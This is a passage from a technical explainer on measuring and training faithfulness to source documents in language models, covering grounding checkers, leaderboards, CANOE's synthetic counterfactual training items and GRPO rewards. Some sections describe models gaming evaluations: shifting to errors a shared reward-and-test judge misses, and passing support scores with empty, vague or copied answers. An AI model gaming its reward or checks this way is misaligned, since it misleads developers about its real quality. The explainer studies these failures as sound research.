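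An all-or-nothing score is especially sensitive to false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, each independently, a fully supported five-sentence answer fails 23% of the time. Long answers then look less faithful than short ones even when neither contains an error.

### One checker as both reward and test

Developers also use a checker to reward answers during training, which makes its mistakes more serious because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including unsupported statements it misses. If the developer measures the result with the same checker, those statements stay undetected, and the score rises whether or not the answers have improved.

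Yu and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3-4B model with their trained judge, then used the same judge to measure the model's hallucination rate, the share of responses with unsupported content. On MultiHopRAG, a question-answering set, the rate fell from 3.29% to 1.02%. But the judge had missed 35% of the responses that annotators marked as faulty in RAGTruth's question-answering part, and 39% in its summaries. The fall may well be real, but some of it could come from the model shifting to errors that the judge misses.

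Pham and colleagues used Bespoke-MiniCheck for the reward and measured errors with Gemma-4-31B, a general model from a different family that played no part in training. They also counted supported sentences with the original MiniCheck and used AlignScore as a further check, and human annotators confirmed the fall in errors. Bespoke-MiniCheck and MiniCheck are related and may make the same mistakes, so the results from Gemma and the annotators are stronger evidence than those from MiniCheck. CANOE's evaluation avoids this problem because its rewards use no checker and MiniCheck is used only for evaluation.

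### Why a support score needs a measure of usefulness

An empty answer passes an all-or-nothing test because it contains no unsupported sentence. A vague answer such as "The lease covers several matters" also passes, though it is unhelpful. Copying from the document is a less obvious way to score well. According to RAGTruth's annotations, 1.9% of the sentences copied from the source were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those the models wrote themselves.

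Testers therefore pair the support score with a measure of what the user gets. Si and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the quality of each response. The two measures can differ widely. On a news summarization task, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B scored 90.3 for quality but only 20.2 on FaithScore. Pham and colleagues count the supported sentences that the model wrote itself, a number that falls when a model writes less. They track refusals and answer length separately. They also filter out sentences that add nothing to the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. To do this, they give the checker the question in place of the passages and discard any sentence that the question alone supports.

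A language model's quality rating is uncertain, and a count of supported sentences can reward wordiness. Still, either measure would show whether a model had raised its support score by writing little or nothing.

### Two maintained leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems, maintains a leaderboard for summaries. Each model summarizes the articles in a private collection, and Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of articles whose summaries score below 0.5. Vectara also reports an answer rate, so readers can see if a model improves its ranking by declining difficult articles. The ranking depends heavily on HHEM, and Bespoke Labs, a competitor, reports that HHEM 2.1 scores 71.8% on LLM-AggreFact. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) added a leaderboard built on FaithJudge,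 in which a large model judges each response using human-labelled examples.

Google's FACTS Grounding, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests a wider range of tasks. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary, a rewritten text or an explanation. People wrote the requests, which cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Some prompts remain private so that developers can't train on them.

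*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, with the same prompts but new judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the whole answer is grounded, and one unsupported claim fails it. The judges also disqualify answers that don't properly address the request. For example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy given in a report, and the model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document supports that reply, but it fails because it leaves out everything specific.

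In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Newer models were not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored far below GPT-5. By March 25, 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026).

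Cheng and colleagues use two judges because a model tends to favour its own output. The precaution may not be enough, since the top four places in December all went to relatives of the two judges. A more basic limit is the judges' accuracy. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, and their published rates imply the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers rejected, of 252 | Accuracy |
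|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (used in the first version) | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Accepting every answer | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

Both current judges are less accurate than a judge that accepts every answer, because most of the answers were grounded. Cheng and colleagues rightly chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers. The older Gemini judge has the highest accuracy in the table, yet it accepted 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers.

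These error rates also affect how to read the leaderboard. If they held for every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would pass 83.3% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.6% with GPT-5, for an average score of 78.0%. GPT-5.2 scored 76.17%, close to that maximum, so judge errors may explain more of the missing 24 points than the model's own failures do. A model whose answers were all ungrounded would still score about 42%. But o3 scored lower than that, so either the judges are stricter on its answers than on those in the sample, or many of its answers failed for not addressing the request. The top scores therefore aren't reliable estimates of how often a model is faithful, and a gap of two or three points between leading models means little until people have checked a sample of their answers.

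## Building the synthetic tasks

Checkers for long answers make too many mistakes to label training data, and human labelling is slow. CANOE avoids both methods by starting from the answer. Si and colleagues choose a fact, then have GPT-4o write a passage that contains it and a question that asks for it. A program can then score a model's short answer by comparing it with the fact, without interpreting the passage.

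### From a database fact to a training item

The facts are Wikidata triples with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (France, capital, Paris). Si and colleagues collected entities from the most visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2023 and used 41 relations, including capital, spouse, employer and head coach. This gave 30,762 triples and 6,316 entities. ConFiQA, one of CANOE's tests, uses the same relations, so it shares an origin with CANOE's training data. Both use popular subjects, which helps because a false passage about an obscure village might not contradict anything the model knows.

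GPT-4o receives two prompts for each triple. The first is for a question that uses the head and the relation to ask for the tail. The second is for a description of the head, about 150 words long, that accurately mentions the relation and the tail. The tail is the answer key, so GPT-4o never has to judge which answer is correct, but it can still spoil an item by writing a passage that doesn't support the key.

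### Four kinds of item

The full set has 10,000 items of four kinds. The table applies the recipe for each kind to the capital of France.

| Kind | Items | Facts behind the passage | Question | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | (France, capital, Paris) | What is the capital of France? | Paris |
| Reasoning | 2,000 | (*Les Misérables*, author, Victor Hugo), (Victor Hugo, country of citizenship, France), (France, capital, Paris) | What is the capital of the country of which the author of *Les Misérables* was a citizen? | Paris |
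| Mixed passages | 1,000 | The *Les Misérables* facts, plus passages about other subjects | The same as for reasoning | Paris |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | (France, capital, Lyon) | What is the capital of France? | Lyon |

In a straightforward item, the model only has to find the sentence that names the capital. A reasoning item links two to four facts, where the tail of each fact is the head of the next. GPT-4o is instructed to leave the intermediate entities out of the question, so the model has to work out from the passage that the author is Hugo and the country is France before it can look for the capital.

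For the mixed items, Si and colleagues combine the passages of up to three reasoning items in random order and keep the question from one of them. The *Les Misérables* passage might appear between one about a Japanese company and one about a football coach. This imitates search results, where only some passages are relevant.

Si and colleagues call these items "inconsistent", which is misleading because the passages are about different facts and needn't disagree. By contrast, each of the 253 items in *WikiContradict* (2024) has a question, two Wikipedia passages that contradict each other, and a different answer from each passage. A mixed item in CANOE has one correct answer, so it trains a model to find the relevant passage but not to handle conflicting claims.

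To build a counterfactual item, Si and colleagues ask GPT-4o for a similar real entity to replace the tail, such as Lyon for Paris. GPT-4o then writes the passage and question from the false triple, using the same prompts as before. Because it writes the whole passage around the false fact, the result should be more coherent than a true passage with one name swapped. Si and colleagues make false versions of all the other kinds of item, including those with linked facts and mixed passages.

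### Why half the passages are false

If every passage were true, a model could earn the reward without reading. Suppose it remembers the right answer to 90% of the questions and would also find the right answer in 90% of the passages. Both strategies would then score 90%, and training would have no reason to favour the passage. On a counterfactual item, however, "Paris" earns nothing and "Lyon" earns the full reward. If a share *f* of the passages is false, the expected scores are

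memory = (1 − f) × 0.9

reading = 0.9.

When half the passages are false, a model that answers from memory scores 45%, while one that answers from the passage still scores 90%. Another reason to include false passages, according to Si and colleagues, is that a model trained only on true ones might raise its score by learning the facts themselves, which would not improve its use of the context.

Training only on false passages would probably create a different problem, because a model could learn to reject whatever it remembers and pick another name of the right type from the passage. It would correctly answer "Lyon" from a false passage but get the answer wrong when a true passage named Paris. The true items penalize that habit. Goyal and colleagues saw accuracy on true passages fall after they added counterfactual examples to an instruction set, whereas CANOE's accuracy on true passages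 rose. CANOE's even mixture may have helped, though the two experiments also used different training methods. Si and colleagues did not compare other proportions, so there is no evidence that an even split is best.

### What each kind contributes

Si and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B after removing one kind of item at a time. They replaced reasoning and mixed items with straightforward ones, and counterfactual items with true ones, to keep the set the same size.

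| Training data | Short answers, exact match | Short answers, containment | Long answers, FaithScore | Long answers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Full set | 67.7 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| No reasoning items | 63.7 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| No mixed items | 64.4 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| No counterfactual items | 62.6 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 73.7 |

Every kind of item improved every measure. Replacing the counterfactual items, which made up half the set, lowered exact match the most, by 5.1 points. Per thousand items replaced, however, the loss was about 1 point for counterfactual items, 2 for reasoning items and 3.3 for mixed items. Replacing the mixed items, only a tenth of the set, also lowered the quality of long answers the most.

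The model made most of its gains without any false passages. Exact match rose from 36.3 to 62.6, a gain of 26.3 points compared with 31.4 for the full set. Some of that came from learning to reply in a few words, but containment also rose by three quarters as much as it did with the full set. So general practice in finding and linking facts in a passage seems to matter more for these averages than practice in overriding memory.

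The effect may be larger on tests with false documents than the averages suggest. The averages combine five groups of short-answer tests, three with false passages and two with true or ordinary retrieved ones, and Si and colleagues did not publish separate results for this experiment. They also report no repeated training runs, so the small difference between removing reasoning items and removing mixed items could be chance. If the counterfactual half still contained linked facts and mixed passages when the true versions were removed, the experiment understates the value of both.

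Performance rose with the number of items until about 10,000 and then levelled off. Si and colleagues tested this only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and suggest that larger models may need more. Performance may also have levelled off because the items lack variety. They all use the same 41 relations and a handful of prompts, so another 10,000 might contain little that is new.

### Substituting names in existing datasets

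A builder can also start from questions and passages that people have already written. Ju and colleagues built Faithfulness-QA this way from SQuAD and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting documents. Their program gathered 76,953 names, dates and numbers from SQuAD's passages and sorted them into eight types. It then swapped names much as Longpre and colleagues had, choosing replacements of roughly similar length. The process took about five and a half hours on an ordinary processor and produced almost ten times as many items as CANOE has.

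The program kept an item only if it passed six checks:

- The replacement appears in the new passage.
- The replacement did not appear in the original passage.
- The passage has changed.
- The passage has at least 50 characters.
- The original name occurred no more than ten times.
- The replacement has at least two characters.

These checks catch failed substitutions but don't test whether the new passage makes sense. The program doesn't change pronouns or shortened names, so after it replaces "Marie Curie" with "Isaac Newton", the next sentence may still refer to "Curie" or "she". GPT-4o would be less likely to make that mistake if it wrote the new passage, but it costs more and might introduce other errors.

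The two sets also give different kinds of practice. Faithfulness-QA has human-written passages on a wider range of subjects, but each item has only one substitution and no chain of facts. Each item also includes the original passage and answer, so a developer could easily mix true and false versions as CANOE does. Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so its effect on faithfulness is unknown.

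### Earlier training with constructed examples

Researchers had trained models on false passages before CANOE, using supervised fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) trained models to follow a relevant passage even when it contradicted the model's memory, and to ignore an irrelevant one. To create the false passages, they showed T5 a few questions with real and fake answers, then had it generate a fake answer to a new question. For example, one passage reports that members of the Warsaw Pact met in Hungary to dissolve the alliance. T5 proposed "Russia", and a program replaced "Hungary" with it. When a passage did not contain the answer, they trained the model to give the same answer it had given without a passage.

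The largest model trained, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, followed false passages about 24 times as often as the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning used the true answer as the target even when the passage did not support it, which teaches a model to rely on memory.

Li and colleagues measured the harm by training models without false passages and varying only how they treated passages that did not support the answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gave the passage's answer to 15% of questions with false passages. This rose to 33% when they used a strict filter to identify the unsupportive training passages, and to 52% when they left out TriviaQA, whose passages came from a search system and often did not support the answer. The same changes raised T5's rate from 37% to 54% and 69%, respectively. As in CANOE's ablation, a model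 can become much more faithful without training on false passages, provided that its training passages support their answers.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the false answers, by asking the training questions again without the passages. PaLM 540B gave the false answer 0.7% of the time, up from 0.6% before training, and the largest rise in any model was from 6.1% to 7.2%. So the models had mostly learned to use the passages rather than memorize them.

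In *DisentQA* (2022), Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues trained a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. They made 30,653 false training passages with Longpre and colleagues' method of swapping names. A passage might describe Brazil as bordering Poland, Romania and Belarus. If asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the model should answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory.

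They first tested how training on false passages affected a model that gave only one answer. The accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter T5 on false test passages rose from 66.8% to 79.6%, and to 85.0% when the training data also included empty or unrelated passages for which the correct reply was "unanswerable". Asking for both answers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.9%.

The two answers were not fully separate, however. The model's memory answer was correct for 44.7% of questions with a false passage but only 31.1% without a passage, apparently because the unaltered parts of the passage gave the model hints.

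Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, used a much simpler task with no knowledge conflict. They gave a model a list of random names and asked, for example, for the first five people whose first name starts with E. They argued that a useful synthetic task must make the model fail often and be easy to score. This task met both conditions, since any name not on the list was a fabrication, and the two 13-billion-parameter models they tested, Orca and Vicuna, gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time.

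Jones and colleagues trained the model to make the one correct list more probable, without using reinforcement learning. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only a sequence of numbers attached to the system message, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They also trained the model to keep its usual output on 50,000 prompts based on SQuAD. GPT-4 then judged the models on web questions, meeting summaries and clinical reports. The average share of responses with unsupported content fell from 25.8% to 18.3% for Orca, mostly because of the clinical reports, and from 35.9% to 33.4% for Vicuna.

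Training all the weights on the names alone made both models worse. Orca's rate of unsupported responses rose to 31.3% and Vicuna's to 58.2%. In Vicuna's clinical reports, the average number of medical terms taken from the conversation between doctor and patient fell from 17.6 to 0.2.

One likely cause was that correct lists of names never contained a line break, so a model could learn to avoid line breaks altogether. It might then write "The items are:" and stop. Training on the SQuAD prompts partly corrected this. A builder should look for features that all the correct answers share by accident, since a model may learn those instead of the intended behaviour. For example, CANOE's answer keys are all short names, which could teach a model to answer every request with a short name.

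### Checking the items before training

Si and colleagues do not describe any checks of the passages that GPT-4o wrote. Ideally, a builder would run several checks, because a wrong answer key does more harm than a missing item. If the key is "Lyon" but the passage supports "Paris", the reward penalizes the model for reading correctly. *LongFaith* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes misinformation in synthetic training data to a lack of verification.

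**A false passage may still contain the true fact.** When asked to describe France with Lyon as the capital, GPT-4o could add details from its training data, such as that Lyon took over from Paris or that the president lives in Paris. A search for the original answer finds such passages but also flags harmless mentions of the city. A checker can then judge whether the passage supports the key and whether it also supports the original answer. *ConflictBank* (2024) filters its passages by testing whether each one supports its intended claim and whether the opposing passages really conflict. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to repair passages instead of discarding them, adding missing facts with as few changes as possible.

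Even a simple substitution needs this check. One example from Ju and colleagues asks which island group uses the rufiyaa. The expected answer is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage still names the Maldives. This may be a misprint, or the program may have missed the name. An automatic audit of 200 items found no original answers left in the passages, but all 200 came from SQuAD, and the rufiyaa question comes from TriviaQA.

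**The question has more than one correct answer.** Several of CANOE's relations, such as award received, employer and member of sports team, often have more than one true value. If a passage mentions both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes and the question asks which award she received, "Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Nobel Prize in Chemistry" are both correct, but the answer key contains only one. Neeman and colleagues found this problem in a question about who wrote Ringo Starr's song "Photograph". The passage credits Starr and George Harrison, and the model was marked wrong for answering "George Harrison". A builder can accept every answer the passage supports, or add a detail such as the year to the question.

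Mixed passages can make a question ambiguous even if each passage is fine on its own. For example, an item has no single answer if one passage gives Paris as the capital of France and another gives Lyon. A builder can prevent this by allowing only one value per item for each pair of head and relation, such as France and capital. Requiring the whole collection to be free of contradictions would remove most of the data. In a sample of 1,000 ConFiQA items, *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that at most 356 could appear in their false versions without contradicting other facts in the sample. Contradictions between items matter for a shared database, but not for training items that the model sees separately.

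**Exact match rejects correct answers that use another name.** Neeman and colleagues examined 73 answers marked as errors and found that 14 were correct but written differently, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". ConFiQA supplies alternative names for each answer, and Wikidata lists them for many entities. CANOE compares each reply with only one answer. Finding alternative names for its false answers is harder because GPT-4o writes them as plain text, which a builder would first have to match to database entries. Li and colleagues had no alternative names for their invented answers, so in testing they accepted any reply that contained more than 80% of the answer's words. This allows extra words but would still reject "Napoleon", which has only half the words of "Napoleon Bonaparte".

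**The substitute is too strange, or not false at all.** In another example from Faithfulness-QA, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to "Kiyomori" instead of Saint Bernadette. A model could pick out that name because it doesn't fit, without understanding the question. Something similar may have happened in DisentQA, where the single-answer model trained on all the example types scored higher on false passages (85.0%) than on true ones (78.3%). Neeman and colleagues suspect that the model could recognize the altered text as unnatural. A builder can test for such clues by giving a model the passage without the question and checking whether it still often guesses the expected answer.

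CANOE asks GPT-4o for a similar entity, which should produce more plausible substitutes, but a similar entity may also be a correct answer. For Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics, GPT-4o might suggest the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which she also won. The passage meant to be false would then be true, and a model could earn the reward by answering from memory. Checking each substitute against the other values in Wikidata would catch many of these cases.

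**The items are too easy or too hard.** *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) generates multi-step questions and keeps those of intermediate difficulty for reinforcement learning. If the model always answers a question correctly, it has nothing to improve, and if it always fails, there is no success to reinforce. Difficulty depends on the model, so a builder has to repeat this filtering for each one.

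**Training data can overlap with test data.** Ju and colleagues divide their items at random into training and test sets. SQuAD has 87,599 questions but only 19,035 distinct passages, so versions of the same passage can end up in both sets. Dividing the data by passage would prevent this. Answers can overlap too. Neeman and colleagues trained a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. On false passages, its memory answers were correct 44.7% of the time overall, but only 12.7% when the correct answer had not appeared in the training data. A builder should compare passages, facts and answers with every planned test, and remove the matches from the training set.

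## Rewarding short answers that a rule can check

Once every item has an answer key, a program can score the model's replies during training. Si and colleagues prompt the model to write some reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, and finally a short answer of a few words. The program extracts the short answer and gives a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The model earns another point if it labels the three parts in the required format. Their method, CANOE, also rewards the long answer.

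Exact match is a crude reward. If the answer in the document is "Lyon", a faithful reply in another form, such as "Lyon, France", gets no reward. "Paris" and "Marseille" also get no reward, although only "Paris" suggests that the model answered from memory.

### One training step

Si and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory and computation by replacing this prediction with the average reward of several sampled answers to the same question.

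Suppose the model reads the passage that names Lyon as the capital of France and samples seven answers, called rollouts. All seven have the right format, but three say "Lyon" and four say "Paris". The "Lyon" rollouts earn 2 points each and the "Paris" rollouts 1 point each, so the mean is 10/7, or 1.43, and the standard deviation is 0.495. Each rollout's advantage is its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

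Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

"Lyon": (2 − 1.43) / 0.495 = +1.15

"Paris": (1 − 1.43) / 0.495 = −0.87.

Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage, so the update makes the "Lyon" rollouts more probable, including the reasoning that led to the answer, and the "Paris" rollouts less probable. The format point has no effect here because every rollout received it.

The advantages depend on how many of the seven rollouts succeed:

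| "Lyon" rollouts out of 7 | Advantage of "Lyon" | Advantage of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.45 | −0.41 |
| 3 | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| 6 | +0.41 | −2.45 |
| 7 | 0 | – |

A single success among six failures receives a large advantage, partly because nearly identical rewards have a small standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions whose answers earn similar rewards. But dropping it would also reduce the weight of questions the model almost always gets wrong, which in faithfulness training include those on which its memory is strongest.

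The full objective, which training tries to increase, is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min(wᵢAᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ for the probabilities that the model assigns to answers with those weights.
- E is the average over training questions and their sampled rollouts.
- G is the number of rollouts per question, which is 7 here.
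- wᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | c, q) / π_old(oᵢ | c, q) is the probability of rollout oᵢ, given context c and question q, under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it.
- clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is wᵢ itself if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits.
- D_KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the original model, and β is the weight of this penalty.

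The clip limits how much the model can change from one set of rollouts. With ε = 0.2, a "Lyon" rollout adds nothing more to the objective once it has become 20% more probable than when the model sampled it, and the same is true of a "Paris" rollout once it has become 20% less probable. The clip matters only if the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts. With a single update, as in DeepSeekMath, every wᵢ equals 1 when the update is computed, so the clip has no effect.

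The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour. DeepSeekMath estimates it for each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the trained one. The estimate is 0 if the two agree. With β = 0.04, the penalty is weak at first. If the trained model has doubled a token's probability, the penalty pulls it back down with a strength of 0.04 × (1 − ½) = 0.02, while a "Lyon" rollout pushes it up with a strength of 1.15. If training has cut a token's probability to a tenth of its original value, the penalty pulls it back up with a strength of 0.04 × (10 − 1) = 0.36. The model can therefore change which source it prefers, but the penalty opposes changes that make its usual wording very improbable.

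### When every rollout fails

If all seven rollouts say "Paris", they all earn 1 point, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the question even though every answer was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, regardless of how many rollouts were wrong.

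The format reward can even strengthen the memorized answer. If one of the seven "Paris" rollouts is badly formatted and earns 0, the other six each get a positive advantage of +0.41. This probably happens only early in training. Si and colleagues saw the format reward rise quickly, and by the end at least 99.4% of rollouts had the right format.

If each rollout has a probability *p* of saying "Lyon", a group of G rollouts contains both answers with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For seven rollouts, that is 98% when *p* is 50%, 52% when it is 10%, and 7% when it is 1%. A trainer could keep only questions of intermediate difficulty, as Goel and colleagues do, but this may not improve the result. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared training a model on 100 counting problems with training it on only the 73 that it had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. GRPO reached 78.8%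 accuracy with the full set and 77.8% with the smaller one.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied how often a model has to succeed before training can overcome a learned rule. To know exactly what the models had learned and what the evidence supported, they trained small models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In one puzzle, a locked chest stands beside a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only the hammer opens the chest. Every failed attempt produces the message "nothing", so one failure could be due to bad luck or a changed lock.

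An ideal player would raise its estimate of the probability that the lock has changed from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The hammer becomes the better choice above 44%, so the player should try the key twice and then switch. A scripted player generated the training games by choosing the hammer with these same probabilities, and the models learned to do almost the same, giving the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO changed these figures to 10% and 77%, which moved the models towards the better choice in both cases, even though most of the rewards came from using the key.

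But models did not learn to switch from the key to the hammer when the training games showed the switch too rarely. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second player, who switched only after four failures. When the hammer appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16 attempts learned to switch, but when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, the key kept earning rewards, so training reduced the already small probability that the models assigned to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

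Runs usually learned to switch tools on all the rules or on none. The test covered nine rules like the one about the chest, and of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, apparently because it had learned a general habit of changing tools after repeated failure.

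### Estimating success before training

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would succeed from the original model alone. They calculated the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches to the right tool and wins:

D = Σᵢ r·(1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ).

Here qᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at problem *i* switches and wins, N is the number of attempts in a group, and *r* is the number of times the model practises each problem. Across 400 runs, the model had a 50% chance of learning to switch with about 35 expected successful groups, a 10% chance with about 10, and a 90% chance with about 80.

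The formula explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 256 covers only 400 problems. The lock has changed in about 5% of them, so the hammer can win in only about 20 groups. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned to switch. When the runs practised the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 learned to switch.

A trainer whose run fails therefore has several options:

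- **Use a larger budget.** With the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, four to eight times as many attempts led to success in 15 of 20 runs, almost exactly as the formula predicted.
- **Repeat problems.** With the total number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs succeeded when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 when it saw each one 32 times.
- **Use smaller groups.** On a fixed budget, they leave room for more groups, and one success is enough to point a group in the right direction.
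- **Continue the same run.** Splitting one budget into eight fresh starts reduced the number of successes from 9 of 10 to 3 of 10.

The number of successful groups a run needed also depended on the training settings. A lower learning rate roughly doubled or tripled it. Adding a KL penalty raised it by about half, as did dividing by the standard deviation, though the penalty in this test had a weight of 1, which is 25 times CANOE's. The main experiments used neither the penalty nor the division.

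The threshold of 35 applies only to this puzzle world, whose language has 108 words and whose models have at most 85 million parameters. The conflict also comes from the model's own failed attempts, whereas in document tasks it comes from a passage the model reads. A trainer can still use the method by sampling answers to the counterfactual items before training and calculating how many groups of rollouts should contain the document's answer. With CANOE's 5,000 counterfactual items, two passes and seven rollouts per question, a 1% chance of success on each rollout would give about 680 such groups.

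Before CANOE's training, Llama-3-8B already gave the document's answer in 49.2% of the short answers on ConFiQA by exact match, so many groups of rollouts should have contained both answers that matched the document and answers that didn't. On harder items, a trainer may need to intervene, for example by resampling questions that every rollout failed, as *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) does.

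### Trustworthy Alignment

In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang, Shi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to counterfactual passages before CANOE did. They used Longpre and colleagues' method to swap names in Natural Questions passages, then trained on both the original and altered versions. In one altered passage, Mariah Carey replaces Lesley Gore as the singer of "It's My Party".

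Their reward depended on which names appeared anywhere in the response:

| Response contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| The document's answer but not the original one | +3 |
| Neither answer | −1 |
| The original answer, with or without the document's | −3 |

They trained with PPO and a penalty for moving away from the original model. They also subtracted 2 points from responses that kept repeating the same string, since a model can get stuck producing blank lines. To make the model try more varied answers early on, they started with a sampling temperature of 2.0 and lowered it steadily to 0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

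The training changed which source all three of their main models followed. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on altered passages, using only questions that each model could answer correctly from memory:

| Model | Document's answer, before | Document's answer, after | Memorization ratio, before | Memorization ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 10.2% | 82.9% | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| Vicuna-7b | 48.8% | 91.2% | 39.6% | 2.0% |
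| Llama-2-7b-chat | 46.0% | 94.9% | 40.0% | 0.7% |

Llama-2-7b improved suddenly, as in the puzzle world. Its reward stayed low until about 2,000 episodes into training, when answers from the document began to appear in its samples, and then climbed steeply. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached only 24.0%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to too few samples containing the document's answer. The evidence that changing the temperature helps is weaker. With a constant temperature of 1.0, Llama-2-7b-chat gave the document's answer slightly more often (96.1%), and its memorization ratio was only 0.4 points higher.

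In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded Llama-2-7b-chat for giving either answer. The share of responses containing the original answer rose from 29.7% before training to 51.7%, whereas the usual reward had cut it to 0.7%. So the reward determined which source the model came to prefer. But only 7.6% of responses contained both answers. They found few such responses among the training samples, so there was little to reinforce.

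A developer may want the model to report what the passage says and warn that the passage is wrong, but the original reward gives such a reply −3 because it names the true answer. Changing the reward would help only if the model already writes such warnings sometimes.

The models' preference for the document did not transfer consistently to other tests. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on Xie and colleagues' coherent false passages, using a multiple-choice format. Llama-2-7b improved from 71.4% to 81.2% on questions about named entities and from 60.0% to 69.2% on questions that require reasoning. Llama-2-7b-chat, the best model on swapped names, fell from 74.1% to 66.1% on the first set and from 73.5% to 64.9% on the second. Vicuna-7b improved on one set and declined on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training generalizes well, but only one of the three models improved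 on both sets.

### CANOE's settings

Si and colleagues use GRPO, so they need no second network, and they replace the three-level reward with exact match. Their main settings are as follows:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per question | 7 | How many answers the algorithm compares |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | How far each update moves the weights |
| KL weight (β) | 0.04 | How strongly the original model holds the trained one back |
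| Clip range (ε) | 0.2 | How far a rollout's probability can move before it stops affecting the update |
| Sampling temperature | 0.9 | How much the rollouts differ |
| Epochs | 2 | How many times training goes through the 10,000 items |
| Maximum input | 1,024 tokens | How much context and question the model receives |
| Maximum output | 1,024 tokens | How much the model can write, including its reasoning |

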